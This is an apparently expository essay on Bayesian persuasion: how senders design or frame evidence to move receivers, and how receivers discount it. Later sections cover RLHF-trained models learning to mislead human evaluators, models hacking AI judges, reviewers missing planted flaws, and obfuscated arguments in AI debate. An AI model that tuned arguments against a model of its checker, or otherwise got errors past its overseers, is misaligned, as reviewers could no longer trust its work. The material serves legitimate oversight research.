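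With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60% by designing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so an incriminating result means the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. An exonerating result tells her that the defendant is innocent. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

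He cannot do better than this. The judge's credences after the investigation must average out to her prior, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). At least half of the defendants in any group she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 are guilty, so she can convict at most 60. He therefore never lets a guilty defendant appear innocent, which would reduce the number of convictions, and never makes an incriminating result more convincing than it has to be.

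The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, or 70% of the time. If she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, she would also have been right 70% of the time. His investigation gave her real information, but he used it to replace 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

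The prosecutor's success hardly depends on the judge convicting when she is exactly indifferent. If the incriminating result raised her belief in the defendant's guilt to 50.1%, the prosecutor would still win 59.9% of cases. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) proves that in nearly all models with finitely many actions and facts, the sender's payoff does not depend on how an indifferent receiver breaks ties.

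The prosecutor's duty to report everything is a stronger assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is roughly true where the law requires disclosure, as it does of American prosecutors, and where researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. They also show that no sender in any other communication game could gain more than a sender who can commit. So no persuader could get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants, as long as she knows his methods and reasons correctly.

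A sender can sometimes reach the ceiling even if it doesn't have to report its results. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a company that runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes. Suppose its product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The company can always run one test, and it has a 50% chance of being able to run each further one. Each test passes every good product and 20% of bad ones. If the company could run only one test and had to report the result, a pass would make the buyer 83% sure. But she knows that the company will keep testing until it gets a pass or can't run another test. A third of bad products get a pass this way, so seeing one makes her exactly 75% sure. The company sells its product two-thirds of the time, the same as if it had to report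 everything.

This buyer discounts the company's evidence by exactly the right amount, so the company never misleads her about the odds. Her suspicion also forces it to use a stronger test than it would otherwise need. Yet she is no better off than if she had never heard from the company.

### Why listening cannot hurt

Neither the buyer nor the judge is any worse off for having listened, and this is true in general. A receiver who knows the sender's rule and updates correctly can never expect to lose by hearing what he has to say. To see why, take the action she would choose if she heard nothing. It is still available to her after every message, so she will abandon it only for an action that has a higher expected payoff given what she has just heard. After each message, then, she does at least as well as she would by sticking to the original action. The payoff from sticking to it, averaged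 over all the messages she might hear, is just what she expected from it at the start. Her average payoff from listening is therefore at least as high. In symbols, for messages *m*, actions *a* and payoff *u*:

Σ P(*m*) × max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *m*] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*)]

The theorem is the main theoretical objection to refusing to hear an argument. It applies however biased or skilled the sender is, since it allows any rule for choosing messages. It does not imply that every message helps. Because the judge listens, she sends 30 innocent people to prison, along with 30 guilty people she would otherwise have acquitted. By her own standards, the harm of convicting the first group equals the benefit of convicting the second.

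Defending a receiver's refusal to listen requires denying one of the theorem's assumptions. She may have better uses for her time. She may also not know the sender's rule or may update badly, both of which are likely for real people. The theorem also compares hearing the whole message only with hearing nothing. Even a perfect reasoner may do better by hearing just part of a message if the sender responds by putting more information into it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies a decision-maker who gets more information from an agent by limiting how much of his transmission she can observe.

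### Committing to a higher bar

A receiver may be able to benefit from the sender adapting to her. Suppose the judge announces before the investigation that she will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 70%, and the prosecutor believes her. His old investigation would now win no convictions, so he designs a more informative one. At least 70% of the people she convicts must now be guilty, so if 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, he can win about 43 convictions (30/0.7), 13 of them of innocent people. The judge is right 87% of the time. If she sets the bar at 90%, she convicts 33% of defendants and is right 97% of the time. The prosecutor still prefers this to winning nothing, although he loses convictions of innocent people that he would otherwise have obtained.

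The announcement would be pointless if the judge didn't mean it. Suppose the prosecutor ignores it and brings evidence that makes guilt 60% likely. The judge would then have a 60% chance of being right if she convicted, but only 40% if she acquitted. The high bar is a bad rule for judging evidence that already exists, but it helps her because it changes which evidence the prosecutor produces. If he expects her to abandon it, he will go back to the investigation that makes guilt only 50% likely.

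A receiver also benefits from a strict standard only to the extent that it is stricter than her real preferences require. A judge who sincerely thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal will convict only at 90%, and the prosecutor will produce the same excellent evidence for her, but she gains nothing by her own standards. Without listening, she would wrongly acquit 30 people. After listening, she wrongly convicts 3.3, which she considers equally bad because each wrongful conviction counts nine times as much.

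She therefore needs a way to bind herself, and *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) suggests a public promise. Its example uses the same numbers as the prosecutor's. Lobbyists want a regulator to keep a tax break that has a 30% chance of being justified, and they commission a study that leads her to keep it 60% of the time. Before meeting them, she could promise voters to abolish it, so that she would lose some credibility by keeping it. If she values a correct decision at 1 and the lost credibility at 0.4, she will keep the tax break only if she is at least 70% sure it is justified. The lobbyists therefore commission a more informative study, and she decides correctly 87% of the time.

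But the regulator breaks her promise 43% of the time, and the average loss of 0.17 from doing so cancels her whole gain from better decisions, although the public still benefits from them. Tsakas and colleagues prove that the loss always cancels the gain when the penalty for breaking the promise is fixed and keeping it brings no reward.

An uncertain cost works better than a fixed one. The regulator might ask for legal advice that will arrive after the study and that has a 50% chance of making the tax break very costly to keep. A study just good enough to convince a regulator with no such cost would then win 60% of the time when the advice is favorable and never when it is unfavorable, or 30% overall. A perfectly informative study also wins 30% of the time, whatever the advice. In the model, the lobbyists choose the perfect study. The regulator then always decides correctly, and her payoff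 after costs rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The best distribution of costs that the theory allows would raise it to about 0.93. The published version, *Resisting persuasion* (2021), keeps the conclusion that random costs help the receiver and fixed ones do not.

Stubbornness might have the same effect as a promise to require stronger evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the credence that the evidence warrants. A judge who started at 30% and moved half of the way would reach 50% only if the evidence warranted 70%, so the prosecutor would have to treat her exactly like the judge who announced the higher bar.

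### When the bar is too high

These gains assume that the sender can produce whatever evidence the receiver demands. Suppose instead that the judge faces an honest prosecutor who has only one test and always reports its result. The test incriminates every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones, so an incriminating result makes guilt 60% likely. The table gives the share of cases the judge decides correctly under different rules.

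| Judge's rule | Optimizing prosecutor who can design any test | Honest prosecutor with one weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Never listens | 70% | 70% |
| Convicts at 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Convicts at 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Convicts at 70% | 87% | 70% |
| Convicts at 90% | 97% | 70% |

With a bar of 70%, the honest prosecutor's useful evidence has no effect on the verdict, and every guilty defendant he brings to court goes free. If the judge cannot tell which kind of prosecutor she has, 60% is a safe choice, because she loses nothing with the honest one and still gains ten points with the optimizer. She should go up to 70% only if she thinks that more than about 58% of prosecutors are optimizers. The right bar therefore depends on the best evidence an honest sender could be expected to have, which is easier to judge for a drug trial than for a theory of the Bronze Age.

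*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies the general form of this problem. If the receiver knows what evidence the sender can produce and which outcome he hates most, she can demand the best available evidence and threaten him with that outcome if he presents anything else. Economists sometimes call this rule "shoot-the-agent". The rule gets her everything she could hope for, but if she is wrong about what he can produce, she ends up carrying out the threat whatever he does.

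A receiver who distrusts a sender can use a quota, deciding in advance how often she will take each action and using the evidence only to choose the cases. For example, a chief executive who has to cut staff can announce that every division will lose 10% of its people, and then ask each manager to evaluate them. A manager who wants a large division can't protect it by writing vague evaluations. If he cares even slightly about the firm, he may as well identify the weakest employees accurately. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota is the best rule for a receiver who wants to limit her worst-case losses and knows neither the sender's bias nor his evidence.

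A quota would be wrong in a real court, but the example illustrates how one works. If the judge convicted exactly 30 of every 100 defendants, choosing those most likely to be guilty, she would be right 76% of the time with the honest prosecutor's weak test. That is worse than the 80% she would get by convicting at 60%, but better than she would do if she set the bar too high. If the prosecutor could run a perfect test, she could be right every time, provided he cared at least slightly about convicting the right people. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions, so under a quota he would have no reason to prefer either a good or a bad investigation. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) considers a receiver who does not know how good a test the sender can run. It combines a quota with a minimum standard, and a sender whose best test falls below that standard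 gets nothing.

The receiver may also gain nothing by committing to a rule in advance if the sender's evidence already exists and he only chooses what to show. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reviews several models of this kind, starting with work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in which ordinary skepticism about what the sender has left out serves the receiver as well as any commitment could. Committing to a higher bar is therefore most useful against a sender who can generate better evidence.

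### Signals that the sender can inflate

The judge has to choose between two actions, but many receivers choose how much weight to put on a signal. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) models a receiver who relies on a score that senders can raise with effort. A search engine, for instance, ranks websites by their text and metadata, which their owners can adjust. The more weight the engine puts on the score, the more effort owners put into inflating it. Some owners are better at this than others, so a high score may reflect either a relevant site or a skilled owner. If they all inflated their scores equally, the engine could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from each.

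In Frankel and Kartik's main example, sites' relevance and their owners' skill at gaming the score have equal variance and are uncorrelated. An engine that did not account for gaming would give the score a weight of 1. Owners would respond by inflating their scores, which would make the score less reliable. The engine would then lower the weight, and owners would inflate less. The process settles at a weight of 0.68, which is the best weight for the data that owners produce in response to it. Yet the engine would rank sites more accurately if it committed to a weight of 0.59. The data would then be more reliable and would justify a weight of 0.74, but if the engine switched to that weight, owners would go back to inflating their scores more.

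The lower weight reduces error for the same reason that the judge's higher bar helps. At 0.68 the engine makes the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error, while the data improve noticeably. On a scale where ignoring the score gives an average squared error of 1, moving from 0.68 to 0.59 lowers the total from 0.317 to 0.289, because better data remove 0.059 of error and underusing them adds 0.031. An engine that kept the naive weight of 1 would do no better than one that ignored the score, and could do worse.

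Most of the discount is therefore correct inference, and only a small part is strategic. When relevance and gaming skill are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight at which the process settles. It never reaches zero, so the model does not support ignoring a manipulable signal completely. The strategic part can matter much more if the best manipulators have the worst products, as when sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on quality. In an extreme case, the receiver does hardly better with the settled weight than she would by ignoring the reviews, while the best weight lets her judge quality almost perfectly.

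Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) shows that when senders have more to gain from inflating a signal, the signal reveals more about their skill at gaming it and less about the quality the receiver wants to know. By analogy, polish may be the weakest evidence for an argument when the most money is at stake.

Underusing a signal helps only if senders respond to the receiver's policy. Frankel and Kartik point out that when many banks use the same credit scores, a single bank that gives them too little weight will make worse loans than its competitors without changing how borrowers behave. A government could improve matters by requiring all the banks to use the lower weight. One reader of an argument written for millions is in the same position as the single bank. Her resistance will not improve future arguments, so she should discount this one only for the way its author selected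 and polished it. She has more reason to be harder to persuade when the sender is dealing with her alone and can see what persuades her.

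## How discounting fails when the receiver updates imperfectly

The proof that listening cannot hurt assumes that the receiver knows how the sender chooses his messages, starts from the right prior, weighs each message by Bayes' rule, and works out for herself what it means. Real receivers do none of these perfectly. How much this harms them depends on which assumption fails and in which direction.

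### A wrong idea of the sender's method

The judge in the prosecutor example believes that the investigation incriminates three in seven innocent defendants. Suppose the prosecutor secretly loosens it, so that it incriminates six in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the judge now convicts 30 guilty people and 60 innocent ones, and is right 40% of the time. She would have been right 70% of the time if she had refused to listen and acquitted everyone.

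The opposite mistake is less harmful. If she thinks the investigation is looser than it is, she acquits despite the result and does no worse than if she had heard nothing. Too much suspicion harms her only if she takes the evidence to support the opposite conclusion, for example by treating an exonerating result as a sign of a cover-up.

A mistaken prior can even help the receiver, because the sender has to compensate for it. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) describes a company that cares only about profit and takes advice from a consultant who cares only about sustainability. Sustainable projects are more likely to be profitable, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated. The consultant therefore has to make her recommendations track profit more closely to persuade it. The company decides correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 60% if it had understood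 the connection. The error helps only when it makes the company underestimate how often its interests coincide with the consultant's.

### Counting evidence too much or too little

Receivers who misweigh evidence can also end up worse off by listening. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) develops a method for determining when this happens. Suppose the judge counts the same evidence twice, perhaps because two witnesses repeat one laboratory report. She squares the likelihood ratio, so the prosecutor can win a conviction with a result that makes guilt only 40% likely. He can then incriminate 65% of innocent defendants and win 76% of cases, and her verdicts are right only 54% of the time.

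Counting evidence too little is safer. Pan and colleagues prove that a single message cannot, on average, harm a receiver who moves a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to the Bayesian answer (linear underreaction). Suppose she hears a message, moves halfway and switches to a new action. The old action was at least as good at her prior, and the new one is at least as good at the halfway point. The difference between their expected payoffs changes at a constant rate as her belief moves from the prior to the Bayesian answer, so the new action is at least as good there too. She still switches less often than she should.

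More evidence can still leave a judge worse off if she discounts it. Suppose she starts at a 30% probability of guilt and moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer. To convince her, the prosecutor has to make guilt 70% likely, and her verdicts are then right 87% of the time. Now suppose he adds a second test to the same report, which proves guilt in a seventh of the incriminating cases and lowers its probability to 65% in the rest. She should still convict at 65%, but she moves only to 47.5% and acquits, so her verdicts are right just 76% of the time. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that the problem is general: Bayes' rule ensures both that more information never hurts and that there is always some decision in which it helps, and no rule that systematically distorts the Bayesian answer ensures both.

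### When the sender explains the evidence

A persuader may add no evidence and instead offer the receiver a way of interpreting data she already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) model this in *Using Models to Persuade*, where the receiver adopts the persuader's interpretation if it makes the data more probable than her own does.

In their main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. She initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If one rate governs all the startups, as it actually does, the next one has a 57% chance of success. A promoter tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which would put the chance at 80%. A constant rate would produce this exact record 1.7% of the time, while a rate that changed after the second startup would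 produce it 8.3% of the time. She believes the promoter's false story because it fits the record five times as well.

It fits so well because the promoter chose the break after seeing the record. He could have put it in any of four places, and averaged over all four, a break fits only 2.3 times as well as no break. An investor who thought one entrepreneur in ten changes like this, and who considered every possible break, would put the chance of success at 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume receivers do not make this correction, because receivers cannot come up with alternative readings and do not allow for the sender's freedom to choose one after seeing the data.

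A longer record may not help, since it gives a persuader more points at which to claim that something changed. Data that arrive after the story are a better test. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great*, which explains how 11 companies came to outperform the stock market. When the book came out, the claim that the companies had changed fitted their returns eight times as well as the claim that they had been lucky. After nearly 20 more years of slightly below-average returns, it fitted 25% worse than the luck claim.

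A story that fits the data well cannot move beliefs far, because data that are unsurprising under a story give little reason to change one's mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no story can raise a credence above the prior divided by the probability of the data under the receiver's own interpretation.

This limit can be very loose. In the prosecutor's original investigation, 40% of results are clean, and only innocent people get them. The limit on the judge's credence in guilt after a clean result is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The prosecutor could tell her that guilty people always know how to make the tests come out clean, and that three in seven innocent people also test clean. Under this explanation, a clean result had a probability of 60% rather than the true 40%, so the explanation fits the result better than the truth does, and guilt is 50% likely. If she is open to any explanation,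 he can win a conviction whatever the result, and she will be right 30% of the time.

The persuader needs a different story for each result, so the judge could protect herself by making him commit to one in advance. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, models a decision-maker who accepts a reading of upcoming news only if it does not change how often she should expect each piece of news. Under that rule, the judge's credences after the two results must still average 30%, so they cannot both reach 50%. However, Ispano finds that both sides can gain when the persuader is free to change his story with the news.

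Discounting a story because it benefits the person telling it works less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a skeptical receiver who marks down the fit of any self-serving story by a fixed percentage. The investor would have to mark down the promoter's story by more than 80% to reject it. Even then, if she were open to any interpretation of the record, a false story that fitted it better could still change her beliefs a lot. Only a markdown of about 98% would keep her close to her prior, and she would then also reject true self-serving stories that ought to change her mind.

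Opposing advocates help less here than when the danger is that one side will leave out facts. If a prosecutor and a defense lawyer can both offer any reading of the evidence, the juror decides as she would have without it, because the side her prior favors can always tell her that the evidence is what she should have expected. Hearing both sides keeps her from convicting everyone, but she learns nothing from the investigation. If she has time to absorb the prosecutor's story before the defense replies, he may even secure a conviction that no later story can undo.

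### Splitting a case into steps

A Bayesian reaches the same credence whether she hears a case all at once or in parts, but a receiver who underreacts may not. Against the judge who moves halfway, the prosecutor wins at most 42.9% of cases with a single presentation but can win more with two tests.

His first test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 20 of the 70 innocent ones, so the true probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 60%. The judge moves only halfway from 30% to 60%, reaching 45%, which she then treats as her prior. Because she again moves halfway, the second result only has to justify a move from 45% to 55% to bring her to 50%. A test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 67% of innocent ones is enough.

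The first test has proved the other 50 defendants innocent. A Bayesian's credence in their guilt would fall to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The half-weight judge's credence falls only from 30% to 15%, so later evidence can still persuade her. She will convict if a further result would move a Bayesian from 15% to 85%. A test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3.1% of innocent ones is strong enough. Everyone who takes it is innocent, but she will convict the few who fail it by chance.

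| First result | Defendants | Judge's credence in guilt | Innocents incriminated by the second test | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 30 guilty, 20 innocent | 45% | 67% | 30 guilty, 13.4 innocent |
| Unfavorable | 50 innocent | 15% | 3.1% | 1.6 innocent |

The prosecutor wins 45% of cases in total. Most of his gain comes from the people he has already proved innocent.

Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the gain is not limited to these numbers. They consider receivers who never rule anything out but come to believe a result if they see it often enough. When such a receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the same one, linear underreaction always lets the sender gain from splitting his case. Linear underreaction also helps a sender who wants the receiver's credence to be as high as possible, and one with a constant bias,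 like the builder who wants his client to overspend. Splitting can also help the receiver, as when a doctor who shares a patient's interests repeats a conclusive test until the patient believes the result.

The prosecutor cannot win every case, even with an unlimited number of steps. Evidence about an innocent person lowers a Bayesian's credence in guilt on average, and the same is true for a judge who moves only halfway. The judge's final credences about innocent defendants must therefore average 30% or less, so at most 60% of them can end at 50% or above. This limits the prosecutor to winning at most 72% of cases. Azrieli and Das make this argument for a prior of 25%, but they do not show that the prosecutor can reach the limit. They contrast this judge with a receiver who treats repeated or related messages as independent. Earlier work found that a sender could lead such a receiver to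 almost any belief.

Splitting also breaks the guarantee that underreaction is harmless, which Pan and colleagues proved only for a single message. Suppose a corrupt official wants to protect the guilty and frame the innocent. His first test proves that 35 of the 70 innocent defendants are innocent and reveals nothing else. The judge's credence that each of the other 65 defendants is guilty rises to 38%, so she acquits them all. Her credence that each of the 35 is guilty falls only to 15%. The official then gives those 35 a second test, which would incriminate any guilty person and 3% of innocent people. On average, about one of the 35 fails it. She convicts that person and nobody else, so she is right 69% of the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored the official.

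### Discounts that survive splitting

The half-weight judge would be safe from splitting if she discounted only once. Azrieli and Das point out that if she kept an undiscounted Bayesian total and moved halfway to it at the end, the order and number of presentations would not matter. If a defendant were proved innocent, her probability of guilt would stay at 15% whatever the prosecutor did next.

She could also discount each message as it came, provided she used the right formula. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of updating rules, splitting a case into several messages never helps or hurts the sender if and only if the rule is "divisible", meaning that the receiver reaches the same credence whether she processes the messages together or one at a time. A rule that raises every likelihood ratio to the same power is divisible, but linear underreaction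 is not.

For example, a judge might take the square root of every likelihood ratio. With a single presentation, the prosecutor wins 42.9% of cases against her, as he does against the half-weight judge, because he needs a ratio of 5.44. He gains nothing by splitting it into ratios of 3.5 and 1.56, because their square roots multiply to the same total. Proof of innocence has a ratio of zero, and the square root of zero is zero, so she never reopens the case. Halving each ratio would not work, because an argument with a ratio of 3, split into two equal steps of 1.73, would count as 0.87 at each step and become evidence against its own conclusion.

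The discount must also apply only to the new evidence. Kobayashi shows that a receiver who gives her prior too little weight is vulnerable to delay alone. If the judge takes the square root of her prior odds at each hearing and counts the evidence in full, the prosecutor can win 76% of cases with a single presentation. If he first holds a hearing with no evidence, the judge's credence rises from 30% to 40%, and he can then win 87%.

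When there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, the judge who takes square roots of the evidence also keeps the protection that the half-weight judge lost. No sequence of messages can make her worse off on average, because her credence always lies between her prior and the credence a Bayesian would reach from the same messages. With more than two possibilities, her credences may leave the straight line between those two points, so this argument no longer applies.

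No formula of this kind protects a receiver who starts with the wrong likelihood ratio, as she will if she misjudges the sender's method, counts one report as two, or accepts a story fitted to the data. An investor who discounted the promoter's fivefold advantage by taking its square root would still favor his story by 2.2 to 1.

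## Why a weaker reasoner may not find the flaw

A receiver can also misjudge the likelihood ratio by trusting her own inspection too much. Suppose true claims come with sound arguments and false claims with unsound ones, and she catches nine out of ten unsound arguments and never objects to a sound one. If the sender offers the first argument he thinks of, her failure to find a flaw has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises her credence from 10% to 53%. But he might write ten drafts, test them against a model of her, and send one he expects to get past her. If all ten are unsound, the chance that she would miss the error in at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and her credence rises only to 15%. With 22 drafts he would succeed 90% of the time, the rate assumed earlier for an optimizer with a false claim.

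The table gives the chance that at least one unsound draft would get past her.

| Share of errors she catches | 1 draft | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the reader becomes careful enough to miss only a tenth as many errors, the persuader can cancel the improvement by writing ten times as many drafts. Writing more drafts is usually easier than checking more carefully, especially if a computer writes them.

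His model of her can be quite poor and still help him. Suppose she would miss the error in 10 of 100 unsound drafts, and his model predicts a miss for 80% of those 10 and for 10% of the other 90. It then flags 17 drafts, 8 of which would fool her, so a flagged draft has a 47% chance of getting past her. He needs only about six drafts, on average, to get one that the model flags.

The table also assumes that she misses errors independently, but real people have blind spots. If she never notices when a study lacks a control group, a sender who knows this needs only one draft, and rereading the argument won't help her. A friend with different blind spots might catch the flaw, unless the sender has tested his drafts on the friend too.

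This search can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that such training made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18.3% on programming tasks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models trained to win another model's approval. Their answers were accepted more often, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

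### How often checkers miss errors

People often catch far fewer than nine errors in ten. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants corrected 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

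Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they corrected it. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

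Experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) did about as well as the programmers. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct assessments. An expert's failure to object had a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.56, or about 1.6, enough to raise credence in an assessment from 50% to 62%. The ratio for the programmers was at best about the same. No one in either study had selected the errors by testing them on the people who would look for them.

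AI checkers have a similar weakness. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favored specific detail and conventional methods, even when those features contained the flaw. The test was easier than real review in one respect, because a real reviewer has no flawless copy to compare with.

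Confirming an error is much easier than finding it. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), AI models at first endorsed incorrect proofs from economics papers and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. They were useful for checking a suspected flaw, but the author had to know where to look. A receiver who asks an AI model whether an argument is correct may therefore learn less than one who asks about a particular step.

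*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a tool in which one AI agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real. The developers tested it with deliberately weak models on three sets of proofs, allowing it to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. Under that limit, a single model acting as judge caught none of the invalid proofs in two of the sets and 54% in the third. A vote over 16 attempts caught between 36% and 69%, and the two-agent tool caught between 58% and 85%.

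Stronger models miss errors too. Liu, who worked on the tool, and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Leading models checked an early draft twelve times and found nothing wrong, but the tool then found an error while running on an older model. Twelve clean reports are weak evidence that a proof is correct if all the checkers tend to miss the same thing. The tool also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally, though the main conclusions of all 11 survived correction.

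A stronger reasoner can also talk a weaker one into agreement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. When the stronger model argued for its own answer, judges became more inclined to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an independent critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge often summarized the critic's objections instead of checking them.

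Sometimes checkers find no flaw because there is none. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. No confirmed substantive error remained in any principal result. One apparent error arose because software dropped the bar over a symbol when extracting text from a PDF. The proofs also had public versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so confidence in them did not rest on human inspection alone.

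### Errors that nobody can locate

A receiver who cannot find a flaw might ask someone as capable as the sender to look for one. AI researchers study a version of this called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*. They found that a dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a long argument whose error neither the judge nor the opponent could locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that some step is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated.

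Their simplest example uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but there is no published fast method for finding them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Whichever range he challenges, his opponent divides it again in the same way. They eventually reach a range small enough for the judge to check, and it almost certainly contains no factor.

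Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in the quick test would be easier to spot. They were more concerned about the physics problems in their experiments, such as those about an iceberg and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and it would not be obviously different from an honest one.

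The debater doesn't need to know where his error is. He picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports his answer, then defends it with another subclaim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

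Spot checks work badly against a long argument with very few errors. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the argument is sound (a likelihood ratio of 1.02). Spot checks work better if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, the same 20 checks would find an error about 88% of the time when it does. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for random checks to reveal a problem.

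The judge could refuse to accept any long and fragile argument, but would then reject many true conclusions. An expert may be justifiably confident because of concepts and intuitions built over years, and an argument a layperson could check would have to do without them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty with AI. Even when a system's own reasoning is short, the version a person could check may be too long for the system to write out. A dishonest opponent can also attack a long honest argument by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere, and the judge will find it hard to tell that argument from one that does contain an error.

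*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to an argument's steps and does not have to find the wrong one. This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also rejects correct ones whose conclusions are too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper rested on a faulty definition, which three of its current authors found and corrected.

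### Misleading with nothing but theorems

A sender may be able to mislead a Bayesian without making any error. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on mathematical theories of rational agency, proved this for a mathematician who learns theorems one at a time. Someone who chooses the order of the theorems can drive her credences up and down as far and as often as he likes, a weakness Demski calls "trollability" in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

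The proof assumes that the mathematician has a credence in every statement of arithmetic, and that a computer program could calculate all of these credences. It also assumes that her credences obey the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", that she gives no theorem a credence of zero, and that she updates by Bayes' rule when someone shows her a proof.

Let *x* be a statement she is unsure about. To lower her credence in it, the troll needs a theorem *t* that she thinks is at most 50% likely if *x* is true. Such a theorem must exist. If it didn't, then assuming *x* is true, she would give every provable statement a credence above 50% and every refutable one a credence below 50%. A program could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones using her credences, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

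The troll now proves to her that *x* implies *t*, which is true simply because *t* is a theorem. But the proof rules out the possibility that *x* is true and *t* is false, which accounted for at least half of her credence in *x*. It rules out no possibility in which *x* is false, so the odds of *x* fall by at least half. If she started at 50%, three such theorems would bring her to about 11% or lower, and ten to about 0.1% or lower.

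The troll raises her credence in *x* by finding a refutable statement that she thinks is at least 50% likely if *x* is false, and proving that it implies *x*. If *x* can be neither proved nor refuted, he can alternate between the two methods forever. If *x* can be proved or refuted, he can still push her credence far in the wrong direction before she sees the proof or refutation.

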